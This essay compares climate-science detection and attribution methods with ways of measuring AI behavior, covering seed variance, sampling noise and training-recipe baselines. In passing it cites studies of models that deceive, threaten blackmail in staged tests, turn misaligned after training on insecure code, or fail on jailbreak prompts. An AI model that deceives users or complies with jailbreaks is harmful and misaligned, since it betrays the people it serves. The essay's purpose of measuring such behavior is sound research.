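# Where the comparison with climate detection and attribution fails for research on AI behavior

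## How climate scientists detect a change and find its cause

Detection and attribution is the part of climate science that establishes whether the climate has changed and, if so, why. Klaus Hasselmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, proposed its central statistical method in 1979, and later researchers used it to build much of the case that human activity has warmed the planet. The method addresses a problem that is also common outside climate science, in which a complicated system fluctuates by itself, the record of its behavior is limited, and that record has several possible explanations.

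Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position. When a company or an outside tester reports that an AI model has deceived a user, flattered one, or threatened blackmail in a staged scenario, researchers need to know whether the model does this more often than chance would produce, or more often than the previous model did. They also need to know what in the way its developer built it is responsible. Climate scientists have worked on the same two questions about the climate for more than four decades and have agreed standards for answering them. Their method is therefore an appealing guide for AI research, though how good a guide it is depends on what the method requires.

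### Two tasks with different requirements

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *What are Climate Change Detection and Attribution?* (2007) defines detection as demonstrating that the climate has changed "in some defined statistical sense, without providing a reason for that change". Scientists say they have detected a change when it is unlikely to have come from internal variability alone, which is the fluctuation that the climate shows with no change in outside influences. This variability can be large. The IPCC's *The Meaning of Detection and Attribution* (2001) explains that the ocean accumulates the effects of passing weather and responds slowly, so the climate can drift for decades even when outside influences stay the same.

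Attribution means establishing the most likely causes of a detected change, with a stated level of confidence. The candidate causes are forcings, which are influences from outside the climate system, such as greenhouse gases, volcanic dust or changes in the sun. Many writers call internal variability "natural variability", but that phrase can also include the effects of the sun and volcanoes, which are forcings. Recent IPCC reports define attribution slightly differently. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter by Chen, Rojas and colleagues in the 2021 assessment, defines it as evaluating how much each of several causes contributed.

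Under either wording, detecting a change does not identify its cause. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt complained in RealClimate's *Watching the detections* (2022) that the phrase "detection and attribution" is so familiar that people blur the two, although they have different requirements. To detect an effect, a scientist needs to know only what the climate would look like without it. To attribute a change, the scientist also needs to know what the climate would look like with the proposed cause, which requires some theory of what that cause does.

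Detection and attribution become the same task in one limiting case, when the proposed cause is all outside influence lumped together. Ruling out internal variability is then enough to attribute the change to that cause, as *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) notes in passing. But this shows only that something outside the climate system caused the change, without identifying what it was.

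Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. The signal may be weak relative to the noise, or the scientist may have chosen a poor measurement. For example, the IPCC says that global average rainfall is a poor indicator of greenhouse warming because extra rain at some latitudes partly offsets drying at others. In an example from Schmidt, simulations that include human influences diverge from those without them starting around 1920, but the observed global temperature left the range of natural variation only in the early 1980s. By that estimate, people had been warming the planet for about sixty years before the temperature record could have shown it.

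Researchers can also mistake chance for a change, and this is more likely when a striking event prompts the question. People ask whether human activity caused the dry years in the Sahel because those years were unusually dry. Observations that prompt a question are a poor basis for judging how improbable they were, a problem the IPCC calls selection bias. An AI researcher who starts from one alarming transcript has the same problem.

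### One equation for both tasks

For decades the usual tool for both jobs has been a regression, which fits the observations as a weighted sum of predicted patterns. The IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007) gives it as

y = Xa + u

The observations, y, are a list of numbers, such as the temperature change in each region, at each height or in each decade. Researchers usually smooth or average the raw records first to keep the broad, slow changes that forcings produce and remove small-scale fluctuations.

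X holds the fingerprints, one column for each forcing. A fingerprint is the pattern of change that scientists expect a particular cause to leave across places, heights, times or variables. They usually obtain it from a climate model, a simulation of the atmosphere and ocean based on physical laws (how far the method depends on such models is disputed). They run the model several times with the forcing of interest and average the results, which cancels most of the simulated fluctuation and leaves the response to the forcing.

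Each fingerprint has a scaling factor, written *a*, which is the number that multiplies the predicted fingerprint to best fit the observations. The usual reason for not fixing these numbers in advance is that climate scientists trust the shape of a response more than its size. Ribes, Zwiers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A new statistical approach to climate change detection and attribution* that estimates of the warming caused by rising greenhouse gases had differed by a factor of about 2.5 for more than three decades. Over the same period, few people doubted that the land would warm more than the sea and the Arctic more than most places. So the analyst takes the shape from the model and estimates the size from the observations. Ribes and colleagues think this trusts the models too much, because they also disagree about shapes, and their own method treats both as uncertain.

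The remaining term, u, is the internal variability. It is described by the covariance matrix, C, a table of how much each measurement fluctuates by chance and how strongly each pair fluctuates together. C accounts for the fact that neighboring regions tend to be warm in the same years, so measurements from two of them provide less evidence than two unrelated measurements would.

C is hard to estimate from the temperature record, which is too short to show how the climate fluctuates over many decades and may have been affected by forcings throughout. Climate scientists therefore use control runs, long simulations that hold the forcings fixed, so that any change in them is internal variability. This relies heavily on the simulation being realistic, so analysts compare what the fitted fingerprints leave unexplained in the real record with the fluctuation in the control runs. An implausibly large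 remainder suggests that an important forcing is missing or that the simulated climate fluctuates too little, and the IPCC does not regard such an analysis as credible. Analysts also compute the margins of error from a second, independent batch of control-run data, because using the same batch twice would bias them.

With X and C in hand, the best estimate of the scaling factors is

â = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

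This is least squares, the ordinary way of fitting a line to points, with a correction for noise. The C⁻¹ gives the most weight to the combinations of measurements that fluctuate least. A modest change in a part of the climate that normally varies little can therefore count for more than a big change in a part that varies a lot.

Knowing the predicted pattern also makes a change easier to detect. Hasselmann (1997) quantified this in *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change*. If a signal is twice as large as the standard deviation of the noise (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), a scientist who knows in advance which pattern to look for can detect it at the 95% level. With the same signal, a scientist who has no prediction and must test for change in ten independent directions at once reaches at most about 60%, and less than 1% with a hundred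 directions. So although detection in the strict sense doesn't require a theory of causes, it is often hopeless in practice without one.

Each scaling factor comes with a confidence interval. If the whole interval lies above 0, scientists say they have detected the response to that forcing. If it also includes 1, the size of the response agrees with the prediction. The IPCC's 2021 assessment interprets the intervals this way. *Trend Attribution 2*, a set of lecture slides by Sippel (2022), simplifies this by equating excluding 0 with detection and including 1 with attribution. That works as a rule of thumb, but a wide enough interval will include 1 even if the prediction is wrong, and the IPCC's standard for attribution requires more.

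### A worked example

Suppose scientists measure temperature change at just two heights. The numbers in this example are invented, but the two possible causes do have different fingerprints. Greenhouse gases warm the air near the ground and cool the air far above it, while a brighter sun warms both.

| | Observed change | Greenhouse fingerprint | Solar fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower air | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
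| Upper air | −0.8 | −1 | 0.5 |

Internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each height, and the two heights fluctuate independently. Both observed changes are at least four times that size, so chance is a poor explanation. Write a₁ for the greenhouse scaling factor and a₂ for the solar one. The best fit solves

0.9 = a₁ + a₂

−0.8 = −a₁ + 0.5a₂

Adding the two lines gives 0.1 = 1.5a₂, so a₂ is about 0.07 and a₁ about 0.83. The margins of error depend on the noise in each measurement. Since a₁ equals the lower-air change minus twice the upper-air change, all divided by 3, noise of 0.2 in each measurement becomes 0.2 × √(1² + 2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.15, in a₁. The same method gives noise of about 0.19 in a₂. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so it runs from 0.54 to 1.13 for the greenhouse factor and from −0.30 to 0.44 for the solar one.

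The greenhouse interval excludes 0 and includes 1, so an analyst would report a greenhouse signal of about the predicted size. The solar interval includes 0, so the analyst would report no detectable solar signal. The sun could still have had an effect, because the interval extends up to 0.44 times the predicted solar effect.

Scientists can also fit each cause by itself. The best fit with the sun alone uses a factor of 0.4, and it misses the lower air by 0.5 and the upper air by 1.0, which is five times the noise. The fit with greenhouse gases alone uses a factor of 0.85 and misses each measurement by only 0.05. Rescaling cannot make the sun alone fit the measurements, because a brighter sun does not cool the upper air.

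All of this depends on the second height. With the lower air alone, the only equation would be 0.9 = a₁ + a₂, and any split of the 0.9 between the two causes would satisfy it. Early studies had roughly this problem because they used a single series of global average temperatures. According to the IPCC's *Detection and Attribution* (2007), the field moved to patterns because two forcings may well produce the same global average but are very unlikely to produce the same pattern across latitude, height, season and history.

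Patterns help identify a cause only if they differ, however. If the solar fingerprint were (1, −0.8), nearly matching the greenhouse one, and everything else stayed the same, the estimates would be 0.4 and 0.5, with intervals of roughly −2.1 to 2.9 and −2.3 to 3.3. The change would be just as real, but the analyst could no longer say anything about its cause. Both intervals include 1, but that means little when they are so wide. A real study would have many more measurements than forcings, which would leave an unexplained remainder to compare with the control runs. This example has no remainder because it has two measurements and two unknowns.

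### The warming of 1951–2010

Ribes and colleagues estimate that global average temperature rose by 0.65 K between 1951 and 2010 (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). To see how much temperature varies without forcing, they divided the control runs of about twenty climate models into sixty-year stretches and measured the trend in each. These trends averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 K. The observed warming is about eight times that standard deviation, which makes this a very clear detection.

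For attribution, they compared the same trend with simulations under different forcings. Natural forcings alone (the sun and volcanoes) produced almost no trend, and the test rejected them as a sufficient explanation but did not reject human forcings alone. They estimated that human forcings contributed +0.67 ± 0.12 K, with 90% confidence, and natural forcings −0.01 ± 0.02 K. The human contribution is slightly larger than the whole trend, which is possible because chance and natural forcings can cool the planet while people warm it.

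Ribes and colleagues obtained these figures by assuming that the responses to different forcings add up, taking the sizes of those responses and their uncertainty from climate models, and using the observed trend to narrow the range. The models alone had put the human contribution anywhere between +0.39 and +1.21 K. The regression described above could not have produced these figures, because a single trend is one number and, as with the lower air in the example, a regression cannot divide one number between two causes.

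The answer therefore depends on assumptions about the models. The main analysis treats the real climate as if it were one more climate model. When Ribes and colleagues assumed instead that the models scatter evenly around the truth, the range for human warming shifted from +0.55 to +0.80 K (main analysis) to +0.64 to +0.82 K, and the observations barely agreed with the simulations. The main conclusion easily holds under both assumptions, but the exact range depends on which one is used, and the data do not determine that choice.

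### No spare Earth

None of these methods is an experiment on the climate itself. The IPCC said in 2001 that to attribute climate change unequivocally, scientists would have to vary the suspected causes systematically and observe how the climate responded, which they cannot do. As it wrote in 2007, there is "no spare Earth". The simulations with one forcing at a time are experiments of a sort, but on a model of the climate.

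This leaves researchers without protection against confounding, where some other factor varies along with the suspected cause and accounts for the effect. Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, regard confounding as a pervasive problem in their field because randomized trials are not an option. They give an example from research on storm tracks in the Southern Hemisphere. One pair of researchers reported that storm tracks shifted more in climate models where they fluctuated more slowly, a link that physical theory seemed to support. A second pair showed that this link was an artifact of the seasons and proposed a different one, for winter only. The new link also had plausible theory behind it, but a third group found that it came from combining the Pacific with the rest of the hemisphere, where the winds behave differently.

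The IPCC adopted a two-part standard in place of the missing experiment. The detected change must be consistent with the estimated response to the proposed combination of human and natural forcings, and inconsistent with alternative, physically plausible explanations that leave out important parts of that combination. (The 2001 version also requires that internal variability be unlikely to account for the whole change, which is just detection.) In the invented example, the greenhouse factor near 1 meets the first requirement, and the sun alone fails to explain the change, which rules out the alternative explanation.

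The requirement that rival explanations fail is the harder one. It covers only "physically plausible" rivals, and someone has to list them. Hasselmann made clear that even if only one candidate on the list fits, nobody can ever rule out an overlooked forcing that would also have fitted. On this view, attribution is a ranking within a finite set of candidates. An analyst who left out the real cause would still attribute the change to another candidate if that candidate's fingerprint were similar enough.

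The IPCC accepted the point and gave what seems the right reply, that this is true of any attempt to find causes from limited observations, and that an unknown rival explanation becomes less likely as scientists propose alternatives, test them and see them fail. Physics also keeps the list of alternatives short, because a forcing has to add or remove enough energy to matter and there are only so many ways of doing that. The old sentence about experiments does not express a present doubt. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* of 2021 call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Scientists still could not experiment on a second Earth, but by then they had gathered much more evidence and run out of alternative explanations.

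### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument about AI behavior concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage, a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting text from an enormous collection. The developer's choice of sources, filters and proportions for that collection is called the data recipe. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves as an assistant, for instance by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that score well. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the data. A training run goes through all these stages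 once and produces one set of weights. Changing only the seed produces a different set. A release is a version that the developer puts into use under a name and a date.

Asking why a model deceives people means asking which of these ingredients is responsible. The cause might be something in the data recipe, a particular stage of post-training, or an unlucky random seed. Some AI researchers already work on this problem under a similar name. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses the term *accountability attribution* for tracing a model's behavior to specific stages of its training, which is meant to help developers and auditors diagnose harmful behavior.

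In research on AI behavior, the developer's choices resemble forcings, and the differences between runs that share a recipe somewhat resemble internal variability, though they may not serve the same purpose. This resemblance is not enough to justify using the climate method, which works only to the extent that certain things are true of the climate. Sippel lists them for students: scientists have identified the key forcings; the responses to those forcings add together, and the noise adds to them; climate models reproduce the large-scale patterns correctly; and simulated internal variability is consistent with observations. Climate scientists have had to defend these claims about the physical world with evidence.

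Many differences between an atmosphere and a computer program therefore do not weaken the comparison. The regression works the same way whether y contains temperatures or rates of deception. The comparison fails where a step of the method relies on a condition that trained models do not meet.

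## Chance variation: what would count as natural variability in a trained model

The climate regression depends on a figure for internal variability, and nobody disputes what that figure refers to. According to the IPCC's glossary, the climate can behave chaotically, so a tiny change in its starting state can lead to large and apparently unpredictable differences later, even though its statistics may stay predictable. Even if nobody had burned any coal, the twentieth century would still have had warm and cool decades. This variability is a physical process that operated throughout the record climate scientists are trying to explain.

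Unlike the climate, a finished language model does not change on its own, because its weights stay fixed. It can give different answers to the same question, since the software usually picks each next word partly at random, but the odds of each answer stay the same. Any other variation comes from changes a researcher makes, such as to the wording of the question, the random seed, the computer or the training data. The researcher must then decide which of these changes count as chance.

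Chance variation in training looks surprisingly similar to chance variation in climate models. Climate modelers isolate internal variability by running one simulation many times with the same forcings and slightly different starting conditions. Deser and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100 such runs. Most belonged to groups whose members differed only by random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ K in the starting air temperatures, roughly the size of the computer's rounding error, and the simulated climates still diverged.

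Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did nearly the same thing to neural networks, which include language models. They partly trained a network, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and kept training both on identical data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies develop into different networks. One of their tests measured how much worse a blend of the two sets of weights performed than the originals. The sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The copies also did not diverge exponentially, as they would in a simple chaotic system, so the likeness to weather is loose.

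The Earth's climate keeps fluctuating, so each stretch of a control run gives another sample of how the climate varies without external forcing. The IPCC's 2021 assessment compared the observed warming with 45 such runs. A language model's chance variation, by contrast, arises once, during training, and observing the finished model for longer gives no more samples of it. The spread between training runs describes other models the developer could have ended up with. Whether those models matter depends on the claim being made.

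### Six kinds of variation

The table lists the main candidates for a baseline. A base model is what pretraining produces, before any post-training.

| What varies | What stays the same | Claim for which this is the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | Weights and prompts | This model misbehaves more than that one on these prompts |
| Wording and choice of prompts | Weights | This model misbehaves in situations of this kind |
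| Post-training seed | Base model, post-training data and method | This post-training causes the behavior in this base model |
| Pretraining seed | Data recipe and post-training | This data recipe causes the behavior |
| Hardware and software | Recipe and seed | This particular seed causes the behavior |
| Data recipe | Model size and training method | Models of this kind behave this way whatever their data |

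Sampling noise is the right baseline for the narrowest claim, and it is larger than many testers assume. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks words). Another AI model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same verdict.

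The verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely word and should give the same answer each time. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how graphics processors round numbers and to inconsistency in the judge. For one of the four models, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time.

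Such flips matter a great deal when reading a single transcript, but much less in an average over thousands of answers, because independent errors mostly cancel. The margin of error on a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a researcher can make it as small as they like by collecting more answers, whereas climate scientists cannot add to their record in this way.

A claim about how a model behaves in some kind of situation also has to hold when the questions change. In 2025, researchers discovered emergent misalignment when models they had trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people in answer to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the reported rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. The rate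 was 6% on the 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance, a difference that repeating the same eight questions would not have revealed.

The form of a question can even reverse a result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. All twelve fine-tuned versions they compared did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by about 3 points, as though the models had forgotten something. When the researchers put the same questions in a format that restricted how the model could answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

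### The seed in post-training

If a post-training method causes a behavior, other people who apply the method should see that behavior too. They will not reproduce the effects of the original seed exactly, so the baseline has to include variation between seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building new training sets to improve their model's accuracy on Greek questions, and interpreted each difference in score, before they measured how much the score varied by chance. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The standard deviation between the three runs was 4.4 points, compared with about 1.7 points implied by the usual ±3.4-point margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions. By their count, the repeated runs invalidated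 five conclusions they had already written down.

The same three runs agreed closely on other measures. All three reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The lengths are the better evidence because the language measure was at its ceiling, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge. A behavior can therefore be stable across seeds even when the model's accuracy varies.

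The choice of seed can also determine whether researchers report an effect at all. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Two models showed statistically significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. If researchers had tested one of those three with a single seed, luck would have determined whether they reported an effect. The estimated effect in all three was in the harmful direction with both seeds, however, which makes the disagreement milder. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, it was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger estimate was statistically significant.

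Large effects can be detected despite this kind of variation. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings but different seeds gave one small model harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case tested, so the seed affected the size of the increase but not the finding that fine-tuning weakens safety.

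Ordinary quality checks may not reveal how much a model varies with its random seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a speech-recognition model fine-tuned with six seeds. The error rates of the six versions were within 0.04 points of one another on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but spread over 8.57 points on a more varied public collection. When the researchers enlarged one test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling margin on their fairness measure became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed.

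Ginjala and colleagues' results also show that the seed's importance depends on the measure and the training data, so nobody can look up a standard figure for this noise. They compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. For one measure of unequal treatment between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%, but for a similar measure across age groups, compression accounted for 90.8%. The seed outweighed compression on 23 of 30 measures, but on only 6 when the training data was more varied and about twice as large. Climate scientists can share one archive of control runs across the whole field, whereas AI researchers may need a separate estimate for each combination of behavior, model and training data.

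### The same recipe, trained again

Claims about a data recipe need the most expensive baseline, because a researcher has to repeat pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this with small models, assembling ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their seeds. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were largely stable across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden failures during training and clearly worse results at the end.

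However, agreement on individual questions was only moderate, so two runs could score the same and still get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means two models agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

Those models had no training in refusing harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran what they believe is the first experiment on whether repeating pretraining changes the outcome of such training. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, with three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Jailbreaks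 are harmful requests reworded or disguised to get past a model's refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its answers that did not refuse.

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists of failure rates. They corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, so two identical models would score 1.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
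|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Data recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs (one recipe only) | 0.844 |
| Data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The same order appeared in all 25 recipes. Models that shared a run were also more correlated than models that shared only a recipe at 150 million and 300 million parameters, with a different set of safety data, and in a smaller sample of answers that the researchers labeled by hand. A model's pattern of failures was enough to pick out the other model from its pretraining run among 75 candidates every time, but it identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 24 times out of 50.

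For the same-seed reruns, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order. A seed is supposed to fix all the random choices, yet the resulting models were hardly more alike than models from different seeds of that recipe (0.844 against 0.814). The change of computers was not the main reason, because the two reruns used the same kind of machine and matched each other only slightly better than the first rerun matched the original, a difference small enough to be chance. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Kwok and colleagues' experiments explain how such a small difference early in training could produce a different model.

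In further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the data made no detectable difference to the correlation. A seed is therefore better treated as a label for a run than as the cause of a model's failures on particular prompts, at least for the one training recipe tested this way.

Even within one experiment, the amount of noise depends on whether a researcher is studying how often a model fails or which prompts it fails on. When Chang and colleagues divided up the variation in overall failure rates, the data recipe accounted for 49% of it (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are too wide to establish that the recipe matters more than the run, but the recipe clearly matters much more for the overall failure rate than for which prompts a model fails on.

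These results are a problem for the many studies that train one model per recipe. As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across the 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also judged which of two recipes was worse using one model from each, and 23.4% of these judgments were the reverse of those based on the full set of models. Three base models per recipe would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

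All these models are small by current standards and come from one family of training runs. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so the absolute failure rates are too high, although the hand-labeled answers support the main comparison. We don't know whether the largest models vary as much between pretraining runs. Size does not remove variation from post-training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the misalignment effect was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other.

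### Two recipes, 10% and 16%

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a developer trains one model on data recipe A and another on recipe B, then collects 2,000 test answers from each model. The first misbehaves in 10% of its answers and the second in 16%.

If sampling is the only source of noise, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 2000 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 2000) ≈ 0.0106

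or 1.06 percentage points. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is 6 ÷ 1.06, or about 5.7. Anything beyond 1.96 passes the usual 5% test, and chance would produce a z-score of 5.7 less than once in ten million tries. The model from recipe B certainly misbehaves more than the model from recipe A on this test. If these are two releases, users of the newer one will meet more misbehavior of this kind, and no fact about other seeds could change that.

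The developer may want to conclude that recipe B is worse, however. Suppose that misbehavior rates vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is close to what Chang and colleagues found for failure rates and Kirouane and Petrocheilos for accuracy. Each of the two models then carries its own run-to-run error, and the standard error of the difference becomes

√(4² + 4² + 1.06²) ≈ 5.8 points

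The z-score falls to about 1.0. Two runs of a single recipe would differ by 6 points or more about three times in ten.

More answers barely help. With an unlimited number, the 1.06 would disappear and the z-score would rise from 1.04 to 1.06. What the developer needs is more runs. The standard formula for the number per recipe, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos also use, is

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

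Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ (90% power). With σ = 4 and Δ = 6, n is 9.3, so the developer needs about ten runs of each recipe. In climate modeling, according to Deser and colleagues, about ten simulations may be enough to detect a forced change in an average, while detecting a change in the variability itself may take about a hundred.

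σ is the least certain number in this calculation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points came from three runs, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. To detect a difference of 6 points, a researcher would need three or four runs per recipe if σ is at the low end of that interval and about 450 if it is at the high end. The formula also assumes that results follow a bell curve. The Greek scores look more like two ordinary runs and one bad one, and the PolyPythias exceptions were bad runs too. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, a researcher who does three runs has a 73% chance of seeing no bad ones.

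### Making the noise larger on purpose

Climate scientists also lack a clean measurement of natural variability. They estimate it largely from climate models, which disagree. Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming*, found that the standard deviation of 40-year temperature trends in control runs differed by up to a factor of ten between models. The Earth warmed by about 0.76°C between 1980 and 2019. That is at least five standard deviations in the models that fluctuate least, but only about two in some of those that fluctuate most. The observed temperature record is too short to settle which models are right, and measurement methods changed over the course of it.

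Sippel and colleagues tested how wrong the models would have to be about natural variability to change the result. They first built a fingerprint that depends less on the size of slow natural fluctuations. It does this by giving negative weight to the regions most closely tied to them, including the eastern Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. They then doubled and tripled the variability in the control runs and repeated the analysis.

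With the variability of a typical climate model, at least 85% of the warming had to come from forcing. Doubling the standard deviation lowered that figure to about 70%, and forced warming was still detectable even with the most variable model in the archive. A typical model's variability would have to be more than six times as large before detection failed. Detection was this robust largely because it used the fingerprint. With the global average temperature alone, as little as 10% of the warming had to come from forcing under the most variable model, even without doubling.

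AI researchers can borrow this test even if they have trained only one model per recipe. In the example above, the claim that recipe B is worse passes the 5% test only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 2 points. Chang and colleagues' figure of 3.44 is well above that. Reporting this break-even figure takes no extra training runs and lets readers judge whether the real variation is likely to be smaller.

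Climate scientists can only simulate other histories of the Earth, but an AI developer can run the actual training procedure again and get another real model. The obstacle is money, since a single pretraining run of a model with 7 billion parameters can take about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper, but it leaves out the variation that comes from pretraining. If Chang and colleagues' percentages apply to their standard error of 3.44 points, three post-training seeds on one base model would reduce it only to about 3.0, whereas three base models reduce it to 1.99.

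So the lack of a ready-made noise estimate is a weaker objection to the climate comparison than it first appears. Developers can measure the variation between runs, and researchers who can't afford to do that can test how much variation would overturn their conclusions. Both groups still have to determine which kind of variation they should measure.

### Whether a seed is noise

Scientists building a theory have to choose what it will explain and what it will take as given. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers often make this choice without noticing. A researcher who studies a behavior across many seeds has implicitly decided that whatever is peculiar to one seed is "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for". That may be the right choice about what to explain.

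Researchers can try to trace a model's behavior to particular items in its training data in two ways. They can ask what would happen if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again, or they can keep the actual run fixed and work out how each item affected that one model. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers commonly confuse these approaches, which answer different questions and can give different results.

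In climate science, physics largely determines what counts as natural variability, because forcings come from outside the climate system. The line between a data recipe and a seed is less natural, because both are inputs to the same training program. It is also less clear that the recipe's effects are the ones worth explaining. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining run affected which prompts a model failed on far more than the recipe did, so averaging over runs would remove most of the differences between models' failures.

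The right choice depends on who needs the answer. Suppose one in ten runs of a training recipe produces a model that deceives its users, and the developer happens to release one of those models. A researcher who averages over seeds will correctly conclude that the recipe seldom leads to deception, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to train with it again. But an investigator who wants to know why the released model deceives people needs to find out what happened in that run.

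## Fingerprints, and the physical model that AI research lacks

Climate scientists are always in that investigator's position, because they have to explain what happened in the Earth's only history. They do this by using physics to predict what each possible cause would have done. The regression can divide a change between causes only if each cause has its own column of predicted effects, worked out without relying on the change that needs explaining.

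### What the physics supplies

The standard case is the contrast between greenhouse and solar warming. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation from the ground and sends part of it back down, which warms the ground and the lower air. The stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet sunlight. It loses heat largely through radiation from carbon dioxide. More carbon dioxide speeds up that loss, so the stratosphere cools while the air below it warms. A brighter sun would warm both layers, with a larger effect higher up, as Dethier (2022) notes in *Calibrating Statistical Tools*, a philosophical study of how the field's statistics developed.

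These predictions follow from the properties of the gases and don't depend on measurements of the stratosphere, so the measurements could have contradicted them. If the stratosphere had warmed along with the lower air, greenhouse gases would have been a poor explanation. When a researcher sees a pattern first and then thinks of a cause to fit it, that pattern could not have contradicted the explanation.

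The IPCC accepts fingerprints that scientists work out from physical understanding, as well as those from full climate simulations. In some regions, for example, warm years tend to be dry, so a warming trend there with no change in rainfall may point to an outside influence.

Physics also predicts roughly how large each effect should be, so scientists can compare that prediction with the size they estimate from observations. If the two differ a lot, the IPCC's advice depends on how much scientists trust the models for that variable. The mismatch may only reflect weak models if trust is low, but if it is high, scientists should ask whether a forcing is missing or has the wrong strength, or whether the measurements are wrong.

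Climate scientists can rule out rival explanations more easily because they measure forcings in the same unit, watts per square meter. They define forcing so that the climate should respond the same way whatever the source, as Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) explain in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* A proposed cause that supplies only a hundredth of the necessary forcing is not a serious rival, even if its timing fits well, unless someone can show what amplifies it.

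The predictions are not completely independent of the observations. Dethier mentions that climate scientists tune their models by adjusting some parameters to fit real data. A model tuned to reproduce past warming is weaker evidence about how much of that warming greenhouse gases caused. Tuning is less of a worry for the pattern by height, because its opposite signs come from basic radiation physics.

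### Working with imperfect models

A more general objection is that the method relies on models known to be wrong in places. Basic fingerprinting assumes that the simulated signal and noise are exactly right, and Hasselmann made clear from the start that this was unrealistic. The noise is a particular problem. By one estimate that Dethier cites, scientists would need at least 10 to 100 times more data than they normally have to estimate even a reduced version of its covariance matrix well.

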